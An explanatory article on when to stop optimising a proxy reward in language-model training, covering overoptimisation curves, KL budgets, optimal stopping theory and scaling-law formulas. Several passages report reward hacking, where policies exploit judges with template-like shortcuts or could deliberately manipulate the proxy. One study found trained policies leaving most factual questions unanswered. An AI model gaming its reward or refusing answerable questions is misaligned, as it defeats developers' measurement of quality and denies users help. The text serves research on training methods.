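# When to stop optimising a proxy reward

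## What is a proxy reward, and why can training on it go on too long?

A proxy reward is a score that stands in for something a developer wants but cannot practically measure at the scale training requires. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, some procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward only approximates what the developer wants, further training can raise the score while making the model worse.

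The model being trained is called the policy. The term comes from older work on games and robots, where a policy assigns probabilities to the actions available in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response, so the policy is a probability distribution over responses. The reference policy is the model before this round of optimisation, and developers usually keep a frozen copy of it for comparison. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that classical reinforcement learning starts from a random policy, whereas a language model starts with strong abilities. Training can therefore damage abilities the model already has.

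One of the two main sources of reward for language models is a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes this method for summaries of Reddit posts. People picked the better of two summaries, a network learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the policy on that network's output. Usually, the predicted probability that response i beats response j is 1/(1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)), where r is the score. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

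The other source is a verifier, a program or judge that accepts or rejects a response. In Lambert's example, the request is for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The verifier runs the code on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and gives a reward of 1 if all three answers are right, and 0 otherwise. The book's sample solution passes, but it uses plain double recursion and would not finish in a reasonable time for n = 100, which the three tests cannot detect.

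Both kinds of score are proxies. The gold reward is the best available measure of what the developer wants, and it must be kept out of training. Human judgement would be the natural choice but is expensive, so researchers often use a substitute. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained smaller proxies on its labels. A gold model can still make mistakes. On one of the paper's prompts, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold model scored the correct answer, a sponge, at 0.48 and a sentence about potholes at 0.55.

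### The rise and fall of gold reward

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an open 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. A cheap language-model judge marked each answer against a list of written criteria, and its mark was the proxy reward. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on separate medical questions and had both this judge and a stronger one mark the answers. The stronger judge is from another model family and costs about twenty times as much to run. Its mark was their gold reward.

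For about 240 steps, both the proxy and gold rewards rose, and the model was presumably getting better. The gold reward then peaked at 31.2% and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy kept climbing to 72%. A companion run on science questions lost 22 points from its peak. The peak is the amount of optimisation at which expected gold reward is highest. Overoptimisation is the regime beyond the peak, where the proxy still rises but the gold reward falls.

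If the training judge scored every answer too high by the same amount, that would not explain why its scores rise while the gold judge's fall. Yang and colleagues concede that the gold judge could produce this pattern if its errors change as the policy changes. They therefore examined which criteria the training judge wrongly marked as met, and found signs of template-like shortcuts in the answers.

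Overoptimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, though the curves look alike. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples, so its score on those examples improves while its score on fresh examples gets worse, and both scores measure the same task. In overoptimisation, as Lambert explains, the model gets better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy didn't quite match the goal to begin with. The medical run shows the difference, because the 72% came from questions outside the training set, so whatever the model had learned about satisfying the cheap judge carried over to new questions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that overoptimisation can appear before training has gone through its data even once, which leaves little room for memorising.

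The standard way to detect overfitting is to hold back some data and watch the same score on it. This doesn't detect overoptimisation, because the proxy reward keeps rising on the held-back prompts too. Deciding when to stop therefore requires a measure other than the proxy reward.

Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In overfitting, the measure is a score on a finite sample. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the true reward rises and then falls with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards, so the medical run is not unusual.

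### Measuring the amount of optimisation

Training steps are a poor unit for comparing runs, because one step may change a policy a lot or hardly at all. Researchers more often report how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy p and a reference policy q it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

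Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. If the policy had not moved, every ratio would be 1, every logarithm 0, and the divergence 0. Now suppose instead that the reference policy gives B a probability of only 0.02, and training raises it to 0.5. The divergence is then 1.27 nats. Making a rare response common increases the divergence a lot, and producing a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability makes it infinite. A KL budget is an upper limit on the divergence.

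The simplest optimiser, best-of-n, involves no training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger n means more optimisation. Its divergence from the reference policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 nats for n = 2 and only about 4.5 nats for n = 256. (In the example with A and B at 0.5 each, best-of-2 returns the higher-scoring response three times in four. Its divergence is 0.13 nats, which is under the bound because the two draws are often identical.) Gao and colleagues found that gold reward rises and then falls under best-of-n, as it does under reinforcement learning. On their riddle, with a small proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward almost four times as high and a gold reward of −0.34.

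### Why gold reward need not fall

Training on an imperfect proxy does not always lead to over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy equal to the gold reward plus a constant. This proxy gives every response the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n can only help.

Random error is more interesting. Let the proxy equal the gold reward plus noise, where both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution across responses and the noise is independent of the gold reward. Gao and colleagues prove that, among responses with a given proxy reward,

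expected gold = mean gold + (proxy − mean gold − mean noise) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

The fraction at the end is the shrinkage factor. If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, the factor is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and 2 extra points of proxy reward bring 1 extra point of gold reward on average. If the noise has four times the variance of the gold reward, the factor is 0.2, and the same 2 points bring 0.4. This is because a high proxy score is partly luck, and more so when the proxy is noisier. But the factor is never negative, so with this kind of error, gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but never peaks and declines. The only reason to stop is to save the time and compute that further training would use.

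A proxy can also be wrong about responses that the model rarely produces. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a prompt with three possible responses, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference policy produces each of the first two 49% of the time and the worst one 2% of the time. The proxy is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score. If the spurious score is, for instance, 0 for the first two responses and 1 for the worst, the proxy rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. This proxy looks sound in everyday use because it ranks the two common responses correctly. Its serious mistake is to score the worst response highest, and that response rarely appears until someone searches for high scores.

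The Gaussian case uses a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for both gold reward and noise. Best-of-n gives the following averages in the two cases.

| n | KL, at most (nats) | Gaussian noise: proxy | Gaussian noise: gold | Rare bad response: proxy | Rare bad response: gold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
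| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

With the rare bad response, gold reward peaks at four draws, and from nineteen draws onwards it is lower than with no optimisation. With Gaussian noise, the gap between proxy and gold reward also widens in every row, but stopping at any row would only lose gold reward. The decision to stop should therefore depend on whether the proxy's error gets worse among the responses that optimisation selects. A growing gap alone is not a reason to stop.

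Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, extend the harmless case beyond the Gaussian. If the error is independent of the gold reward and light-tailed (very large errors are at least exponentially rare), and the gold reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the constraint on the policy raises gold reward without limit. This result depends heavily on independence. They construct a proxy whose error averages zero at every level of gold reward, but which still misleads under strong selection. It is noisy for middling responses (gold between −1 and 1, error variance 4) and exact for all the others. Among responses with a proxy reward above 1, the average gold reward is 0.74. Above 3 it is only 0.34, because mediocre responses that score highly through error far outnumber the excellent ones.

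Real reward models evidently break at least one of the assumptions, because Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. They mostly attribute the fall to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, and a policy optimised against it will produce answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that error and quality are dependent, but they say more research is needed on why high-error responses should be bad.

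There is some dispute about how general the fall is. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) say in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that a rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among responses, including best-of-n. This cannot be true for every proxy, because the constant offset and the Gaussian case are counterexamples. Wahi reads their analysis as allowing four patterns, depending on conditions: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, immediate decline, and a decline then a recovery.

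Another outcome seen in experiments is that gold reward mostly levels off. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies for 600 steps with a penalty on KL divergence. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, with both measured in standard deviations. In one run, gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, and across the main runs it never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The researchers attribute this plateau to the penalty.

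A flat average does not rule out harm, though. After training against one of the two proxies, policies left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% for the same models before reinforcement learning. They typically explained how to look the answer up instead. Wang and colleagues tested only the starting and final policies this way, so it is unclear whether the habit developed before gold reward levelled off or afterwards, when further training seemed harmless.

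## How is the choice to stop posed as an optimal stopping problem?

Optimal stopping is the branch of probability theory that studies when to act as information arrives piece by piece. According to Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, it began with Abraham Wald's work on sequential statistics, where an experimenter decides after each observation whether to take another. Training takes the same form if we divide the run into blocks of, say, 20 steps and let the developer decide after each block whether to run another.

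The state is everything the developer knows when deciding whether to stop that is relevant to the future, such as the evaluation results so far and the KL divergence from the reference policy. The payoff for stopping is the model's gold reward. The cost of continuing is the compute, evaluation and delay involved. Payoff and cost must be in the same unit, so someone has to decide how many points of gold reward to subtract for each block of training.

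### The Bellman equation and the one-step look-ahead rule

The value of a state is the net payoff that the developer can expect by deciding as well as possible from there on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V_k(s) = max{ g(s), −c + E[V_{k+1}(s′)] },

where s is the state after k blocks, g(s) is the payoff for stopping, c is the cost of a block, and s′ is the state after one more block, which is random. At the last block that the budget allows, the value is simply g(s), so one can solve the equation backwards from there.

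Suppose gold reward is 60 now, and would be 59 after one more block and 63 after two. Each block carries a penalty of 0.5, and the budget allows only two more. The value after two blocks is 63. After one block, the developer can stop with 59 or continue for 63 − 0.5 = 62.5, so the value is 62.5. At present, the developer can stop with 60 or continue for 62.5 − 0.5 = 62. The developer should therefore continue, even though the next block would lower gold reward.

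Solving the equation exactly is rarely practical because it requires computing a value for every possible history. In *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a later chapter of the textbook, Ferguson notes that ten possible observations at each of 20 stages make the problem too large for a computer. A common shortcut is the one-step look-ahead rule, which compares stopping now with running exactly one more block and then stopping. The developer stops as soon as the expected gain from that block is no larger than its cost.

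This rule can stop too early but never too late. It continues only if stopping after one more block is better than stopping now, and in that case continuing is optimal. Otherwise it stops, even though a longer run might still be better. In the example above, the rule compares 60 with 59 − 0.5 and stops, which misses a net gain of 2 points. Comparing stopping now with stopping at each fixed later date would catch this case.

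Ferguson proves that the look-ahead rule is optimal for any monotone problem with a final stage. A problem is monotone if, once the rule's condition for stopping holds, it holds at every later stage, whatever happens in between. The proof works backwards from the final stage. One stage before the end, the Bellman equation involves the same comparison as the look-ahead rule, so if the condition holds there, the value is the payoff for stopping. The two comparisons are therefore also the same one stage earlier, and so on back to the present.

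The problem would be monotone if the gold reward rose more and more slowly and then fell, and if the developer could observe it. A temporary dip breaks this condition. So does noisy measurement, because one bad reading can make the next block look worthless and a later good reading can make continuing look worthwhile again. In a real run, the rule's "continue" result is therefore more reliable than its "stop" result, provided that the forecast for the next block is sound.

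Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, simulated a run with a simple gold curve. If θ is the amount of training, the proxy reward is 1 − e^−θ and the gold reward is the proxy reward minus a hidden penalty of 0.15θ. As θ increases, the proxy reward grows at the rate e^−θ and the penalty grows at the constant rate 0.15. Gold reward peaks where the two rates are equal, at θ = 1.90. The simulation reached this peak around step 10, with a gold reward of 0.565. By step 60, the proxy reward had risen from 0.847 to 0.969, but the gold reward had fallen to 0.449.

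They then tried stopping when a noisy measurement stopped improving. Runs that measured the gold reward stopped at step 9.2 on average, with a reward of 0.560. Runs that measured the proxy stopped at step 19.0, with a reward of 0.547. The proxy did nearly as well only because, in this toy model, it flattens soon after the gold reward peaks, and noise then hides its small remaining growth. In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, the proxy was still rising hundreds of steps after the gold peak, so the same rule would probably have stopped far too late.

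### A payoff that nobody sees

The Bellman equation above assumes that the developer knows g(s). In training, evaluations give only noisy evidence about the gold reward, so the standard remedy is to replace the payoff with its expected value given that evidence.

In Ferguson's proofreading problem, an author must decide when to stop rereading a manuscript without knowing how many misprints remain. Each reading costs money, and so does each misprint that nobody catches. Suppose the number of misprints has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 100, each reading catches half of those remaining on average, and a reading costs as much as five missed misprints. The expected catch is 50 on the first reading, then 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.1. The author should stop after four readings, because the fifth is expected to catch fewer than the five misprints needed to cover its cost.

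Under these assumptions, the number of misprints caught so far doesn't change the forecast, so the author can fix the number of readings in advance. A developer who fixes the number of training steps in advance similarly assumes that measurements during the run would not change the plan. The analogy is limited because a reading in this model never adds misprints, whereas a block of training can lower gold reward.

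Usually the evidence does matter, and the state then has to include what the developer believes. *Applications. Markov Models*, another chapter by Ferguson, covers a statistician who pays for each observation and must choose between two hypotheses. The best decision depends only on the current probability that a given hypothesis is true, so this one number can replace the whole history of observations. In training, one number is not enough, because the belief would have to cover at least the current gold reward and whether it is rising or falling. A simpler approach is to stop when a statistical test detects a decline.

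### Halting the run and choosing a checkpoint

Deciding when to halt the run is separate from deciding which checkpoint to keep. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a similar split for an agent that cannot see the true state. The agent first decides whether to stop and, if it does, picks one of several stopping actions. For a developer, keeping a particular checkpoint is one such action.

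If the run has saved its checkpoints, training is a search with recall, where the searcher can go back to an earlier option. Training past the peak in gold reward then wastes compute but does no lasting harm, as long as the gold measurements can be used to identify the earlier, better checkpoint.

Suppose one more block changes gold reward by +3 with probability 0.4 or by −5 with probability 0.6, and costs 0.5. Without recall, the expected change is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 5 = −1.8, so the developer should stop. With recall and perfect measurement, the developer returns to the old checkpoint after a bad block, so the change is 0. The expected gain is then 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which exceeds the cost, so the developer should continue.

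Now suppose the measurement correctly identifies the better checkpoint only 80% of the time. The developer keeps a good new checkpoint with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and a bad one with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The expected gain is 0.32 × 3 − 0.12 × 5 = 0.36, which is less than the cost, so the developer should stop.

| Situation | Expected change in gold reward | After the cost of 0.5 | Decision |
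| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No recall | −1.8 | −2.3 | Stop |
| Recall, perfect measurement | 1.2 | 0.7 | Continue |
| Recall, measurement right 80% of the time | 0.36 | −0.14 | Stop |

The break-even accuracy is about 83%. Below about 71%, the developer would do better to keep the old checkpoint whatever the measurement showed. If the odds stay the same for every later block, no later block can gain more than 0.36 either. The problem is then monotone, so stopping in the last row is optimal.

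The choice of measurement affects which checkpoint looks best. Chen and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model to cope when a software tool it needs is missing. Its score on validation tasks resembling the training data rose from 0.602 to a maximum of 0.718 at step 35, but its score on a separate public benchmark was highest at step 15. If the benchmark better reflects what the developer wants, stopping at step 35 wasted 20 steps of compute, though the developer could still use the step-15 checkpoint. However, the step-15 benchmark score came from a single evaluation, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high (the winner's curse).

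### Pandora's box

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) poses the classic search problem with recall from economics. Pandora faces a set of closed boxes, each containing an independent random reward whose distribution she knows. Opening a box costs money. She can stop at any time and collect the largest reward she has found.

Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation price z. Ignoring the delay in opening a box, it solves

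E[max(x − z, 0)] = c,

where x is the reward in the box and c is the cost of opening it. If Pandora already held a reward of exactly z, the box would be just worth opening. She should always open the remaining box with the highest reservation price, and stop once her best reward exceeds the reservation prices of all the closed boxes.

Outcomes below z have no effect on the reservation price, because Pandora would never keep them. For the same average reward, she should therefore prefer a box with more widely spread outcomes. Likewise, in the training example with recall and perfect measurement, the next block would still be worth running if the bad outcome were −50 instead of −5. If measurement is only 80% accurate, the size of the loss matters, because the developer sometimes keeps the bad checkpoint.

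### Best-of-n as a search through boxes

Best-of-n sampling fits Pandora's problem closely. Each response is a box, its score is the reward, and all the boxes for a prompt have the same distribution. The rule then reduces to drawing responses until one scores at least z.

For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, *Applications. Markov Models* gives the threshold as 1 − √(2c), as long as c, the amount deducted for each response, is at most 0.5. If c is 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. The search then takes five responses on average and ends with an average score of 0.9, or 0.8 after deductions. If the number of responses is fixed in advance, the best number is six, which gives an average of 0.74 after deductions.

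The same rule is optimal whether or not the searcher can go back to an earlier response. A response that was not good enough to stop for when it appeared will not be good enough later, because the prospects from searching further are the same. This ability to go back, called recall, matters in training because the prospects change as training continues, and the next checkpoint may well be worse than the current one.

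In practice, the distribution of scores differs from prompt to prompt and is unknown in advance. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, therefore estimate the threshold while sampling. After each response, their algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on the threshold, and it stops when the best score so far exceeds that bound. The bound starts high to guard against stopping too early, then falls as responses accumulate. For exponentially distributed rewards, they prove that when the confidence bounds hold, the expected shortfall relative to someone who knows the distribution is at most about the average reward of one draw, up to logarithmic factors.

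The version tested on language models is more approximate. It fits an exponential curve to the upper half of the exponentiated scores and uses the estimated 99th percentile as the benchmark for a good response. A response at or above the benchmark has an acceptance rate of 1, and one that scores a point below it has a rate of 0.54. The tests used 200 prompts, four language models and two reward models. For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, the method needed 15% to 35% fewer responses than best-of-n with a fixed n needed for the same quality. When both methods used the same average number of responses, it found the higher score in more than 54% of comparisons for most cost settings, counting each tie as half a win.

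These scores are proxy rewards, however, and stopping optimally for the proxy can be harmful. In the earlier prompt with three possible responses, the worst response appears 2% of the time and has the highest proxy reward, 0.64, while the best response has a proxy reward of 0.54. Once the search has found the best response, another draw improves the proxy reward by 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 on average. If a draw costs more than 0.002 (and less than about 0.09), the search stops there, and the average gold reward is 0.88. If a draw costs less than 0.002, the search continues until it finds the worst response, which has a gold reward of 0.40. Lowering the cost per draw therefore makes the outcome worse, because the rule accounts for the cost of compute but not the error in the proxy.

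### Stopping a model that refines its own answers

*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) also applies the Bellman equation, in this case to a model that revises its own work. The model writes a program, receives a score, and tries again. The state x is the best score so far, between 0 and 1. A program scores 0 if it fails its tests, and otherwise its score depends on how much time and memory it uses. The payoff is βx, where β is the value in dollars of a perfect score, and each revision has a fixed cost.

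They had three commercial models revise their programs ten times on each of 50 tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four revisions, while the total cost grew roughly linearly. They then fitted a curve to predict the next score from the current best. On this curve, a higher current best never predicted a lower next score, and the expected improvement shrank as the current best rose.

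If both properties hold exactly, it is optimal to stop once the best score so far exceeds a fixed threshold, which is the same at every revision. The problem is monotone because the best score so far can never fall and the expected improvement can never rise. The threshold is therefore the score at which β times the expected improvement from one more revision equals the cost of that revision. For Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models, a revision cost about one cent on average. With β = 0.01, even a perfect score would be worth only one cent, so it is optimal to stop very early.

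On 50 new tasks, the threshold rule had a higher average net payoff than either an adaptive rule from earlier work or any fixed number of revisions from one to six. This held for all three models and all four values of β. The optimality proof applies only to the fitted curve, so the evidence for the real models is this comparison, which used tasks from a single coding benchmark.

### What a stopping error costs

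Stopping one block too early or too late can do little harm or a lot, depending on where it happens. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated the loss for an AI agent that receives a ranked list of software tools and must decide how far down the list to go. With more tools, the agent is more likely to have what it needs, but each tool adds a penalty.

The gap at each point is the payoff for stopping there minus the best payoff available at any later point. Stopping is right when the gap is positive. The total regret (the best possible payoff minus the payoff obtained) provably equals the sum of the sizes of the gaps at the points where the decision was wrong.

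The same arithmetic applies to a training run without recall. Suppose the payoffs after costs at five successive checkpoints are 10, 12, 15, 11 and 8. The gaps at the first four are −5, −3, 4 and 3. A developer who stops at the first checkpoint makes one error, with a regret of 5. A developer who runs to the end wrongly continues at the third and fourth checkpoints, for a regret of 4 + 3 = 7, which equals 15 − 8. With recall and reliable measurements, the second developer could go back to the third checkpoint and lose only the compute for the last two blocks.

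Feng and colleagues show that, when the gap is uncertain, stopping when the expected gap is positive minimises the average size of these errors. This rule can differ from stopping when stopping is probably right. If there is a 70% chance that continuing loses 1 point and a 30% chance that it gains 4, the expected gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so continuing is better on average even though it will probably lose a point.

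Even perfect knowledge of the current state is not enough to decide whether to stop. An agent might know exactly how likely it is to have all the tools it needs and still not know whether the next one is worth acquiring. Similarly, a developer who has measured the current gold reward precisely still needs to estimate how further training would change it, which requires at least two measurements or a model of the curve.

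Feng and colleagues trained a stopping rule on past tasks, weighting each error by the size of its gap. In all ten settings of their main benchmark, it did better than a rule that predicts whether the current tools are sufficient. A developer with complete gold curves from past runs could train a halting rule in the same way. But the gap is calculated from the best later payoff, which is known only in hindsight. A developer who continues may miss that payoff, so a rule trained on these gaps may continue too readily.

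### What does not carry over to training

Hammar et al. and Kalayci et al. both assume that the searcher sees each candidate's true score before deciding whether to stop. This makes recall safe, because the candidate with the best score so far is the best candidate so far. In training, the checkpoint with the best measured score may not have the highest gold reward, and measuring costs money.

Weitzman's boxes are also independent, whereas each checkpoint grows out of the one before it. Weitzman warned that with dependent rewards the optimal strategy could become very complicated, because opening one box also teaches the searcher about others. This partly helps a developer, since a measurement at step 300 is informative about step 320, but a bad block also gives the next one a worse starting point. In the example with +3 and −5, a bad block leaves the latest checkpoint 5 points below the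 saved one, and even a good block after it would leave the developer 2 points short. If the odds never change and measurement is perfect, the best plan is to continue until the first bad block and then return to the checkpoint before it, for an expected net gain of about 1.17 points. The developer could also restart from the saved checkpoint with different random choices, which is closer to opening a new box.

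The odds are much harder to estimate for training. Hammar and colleagues fitted their curve to hundreds of revisions, and Kalayci and colleagues could generate 960 responses for every combination of prompt, language model and reward model. A developer may have only one run of a particular model against a particular reward, and has no data on the decline in gold reward until the run has passed the peak. The developer therefore needs information from outside the run, such as the curves of smaller models or a theory of their shape, to forecast how the next block will change gold reward.

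## Where does the true reward peak, and can the peak be predicted?

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to describe the whole gold curve with a formula, which a developer could use to calculate where the curve peaks. They used their 6-billion-parameter gold model instead of human judges because fitting a curve takes many measurements of small differences.

This gold model scored pairs of responses written by the policy and always labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons to train the proxies and the rest to check them. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. They set the starting policy's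 average reward to 0 and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting average.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gold reward R closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

Here a controls the initial rise and b controls the decline, and each method has its own values of both. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several on their data and keeping the ones that worked best, rather than deriving them from a theory. The second formula must be wrong very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes this, but that version predicted the later part of the curve substantially less well.

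The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the gold reward roughly matched the formula's predictions. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula to the early part of each curve and compared it with the rest. This is weaker evidence because they had already seen those curves when they chose the formula. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which is the score a developer can track without extra measurement.

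### Deriving the peak

Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, R = a·d − b·d², so the slope is a − 2b·d and the peak is at d = a/(2b). The gold reward there is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper labels a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats. Solving ln n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147 draws. Gold reward falls back to its starting level at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws.

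For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·ln d − b. This is zero when ln d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1),

and the gold reward there is b·d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, d is e^1.5 ≈ 4.48. The peak is therefore at about 20 nats, with a gold reward of 1.79, and gold reward is back at its starting level by about 148 nats.

A peak measured with best-of-n can't be used as a KL budget for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, and its divergence grows roughly as ln n. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the previous step's policy, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may be unrelated to reward. The two methods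 look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold reward.

### The cost of missing the peak

The peak's location is hard to estimate because it depends on the exponential of a/b. Suppose the true value of b in the reinforcement learning example is 0.4, but the developer estimates 0.36. The predicted peak moves from 20 nats to 35. If the developer trains to 35 nats, gold reward is 1.71 instead of 1.79, a loss of under 5%, because the curve is nearly flat around its top.

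More generally, a run that stops at x times the peak distance achieves a fraction x(2 − x) of the peak gold reward under the best-of-n formula, and x(1 − ln x) under the reinforcement learning formula. The fractions in terms of KL divergence are as follows.

| KL at the stop ÷ KL at the peak | Best-of-n: share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
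| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 95% | 98% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 9 | −300% | −30% |

In reinforcement learning, stopping at half or twice the best divergence loses fairly little true reward, but it is easy to miss by more than that. If d grows in proportion to the number of steps, doubling the divergence takes only 41% more steps.

A large underestimate of b loses much more of the peak gain than a large overestimate. If the developer estimates b as 0.5, the run stops at 7 nats and keeps 91% of the peak gain. If the estimate is 0.3, the run continues to 106 nats and keeps only 38%. A developer who is very unsure of b should therefore lean towards stopping early.

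The flat top also gives less protection when the proxy is good. A more robust proxy has a smaller b, which makes a/b larger and the predicted peak more sensitive to errors in b. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, underestimating b by 10% loses 23% of the peak gain. Underestimating it by 20% extends the run until the model is worse than before training.

All of this assumes that gold reward changes smoothly. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may break down if a policy becomes capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, which their models were too weak to do. If a policy discovers an exploit, gold reward may drop within a few steps, leaving no flat region to stop in. A 5% loss in average reward could also come from a few severe failures, which matter more than the average in some applications.

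### What determines a and b

If a and b followed known trends, a developer could estimate them from cheaper experiments and predict the peak before the main run. The clearest trend was with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy, while b fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. In the example above, reducing b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises it from 1.79 to 3.09. An error in the trend for b would therefore cause a proportionally larger error in the predicted peak.

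More training comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but a and b followed no clean pattern as the amount of data changed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later tried to fill this gap. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't.

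Policy size had surprisingly little effect on where the gold reward peaked. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, which lowers the reward during training in proportion to the divergence. They tried several penalty strengths with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and used no penalty in their other reinforcement learning runs. At any given divergence, the gold reward was about the same for every penalty strength. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping early.

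The penalty changed where on the curve the run ended, but did not change a, b or the peak. It increased the proxy reward at a given divergence, but this only widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, and they could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

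Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons during the run should move the peak itself. If a developer does this in k equal rounds, if a and b stay the same each time, and if the distances simply add up, the formula becomes

R = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. Two rounds would raise the example's peak from 1.79 to 3.59. This is a calculation, not an experimental result. It can't hold for every k, because gold reward would then grow without limit as the rounds got shorter.

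### Tests of the formulas in other settings

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that have no separate reward model. The best known of these is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. A coefficient controls how strongly the method keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

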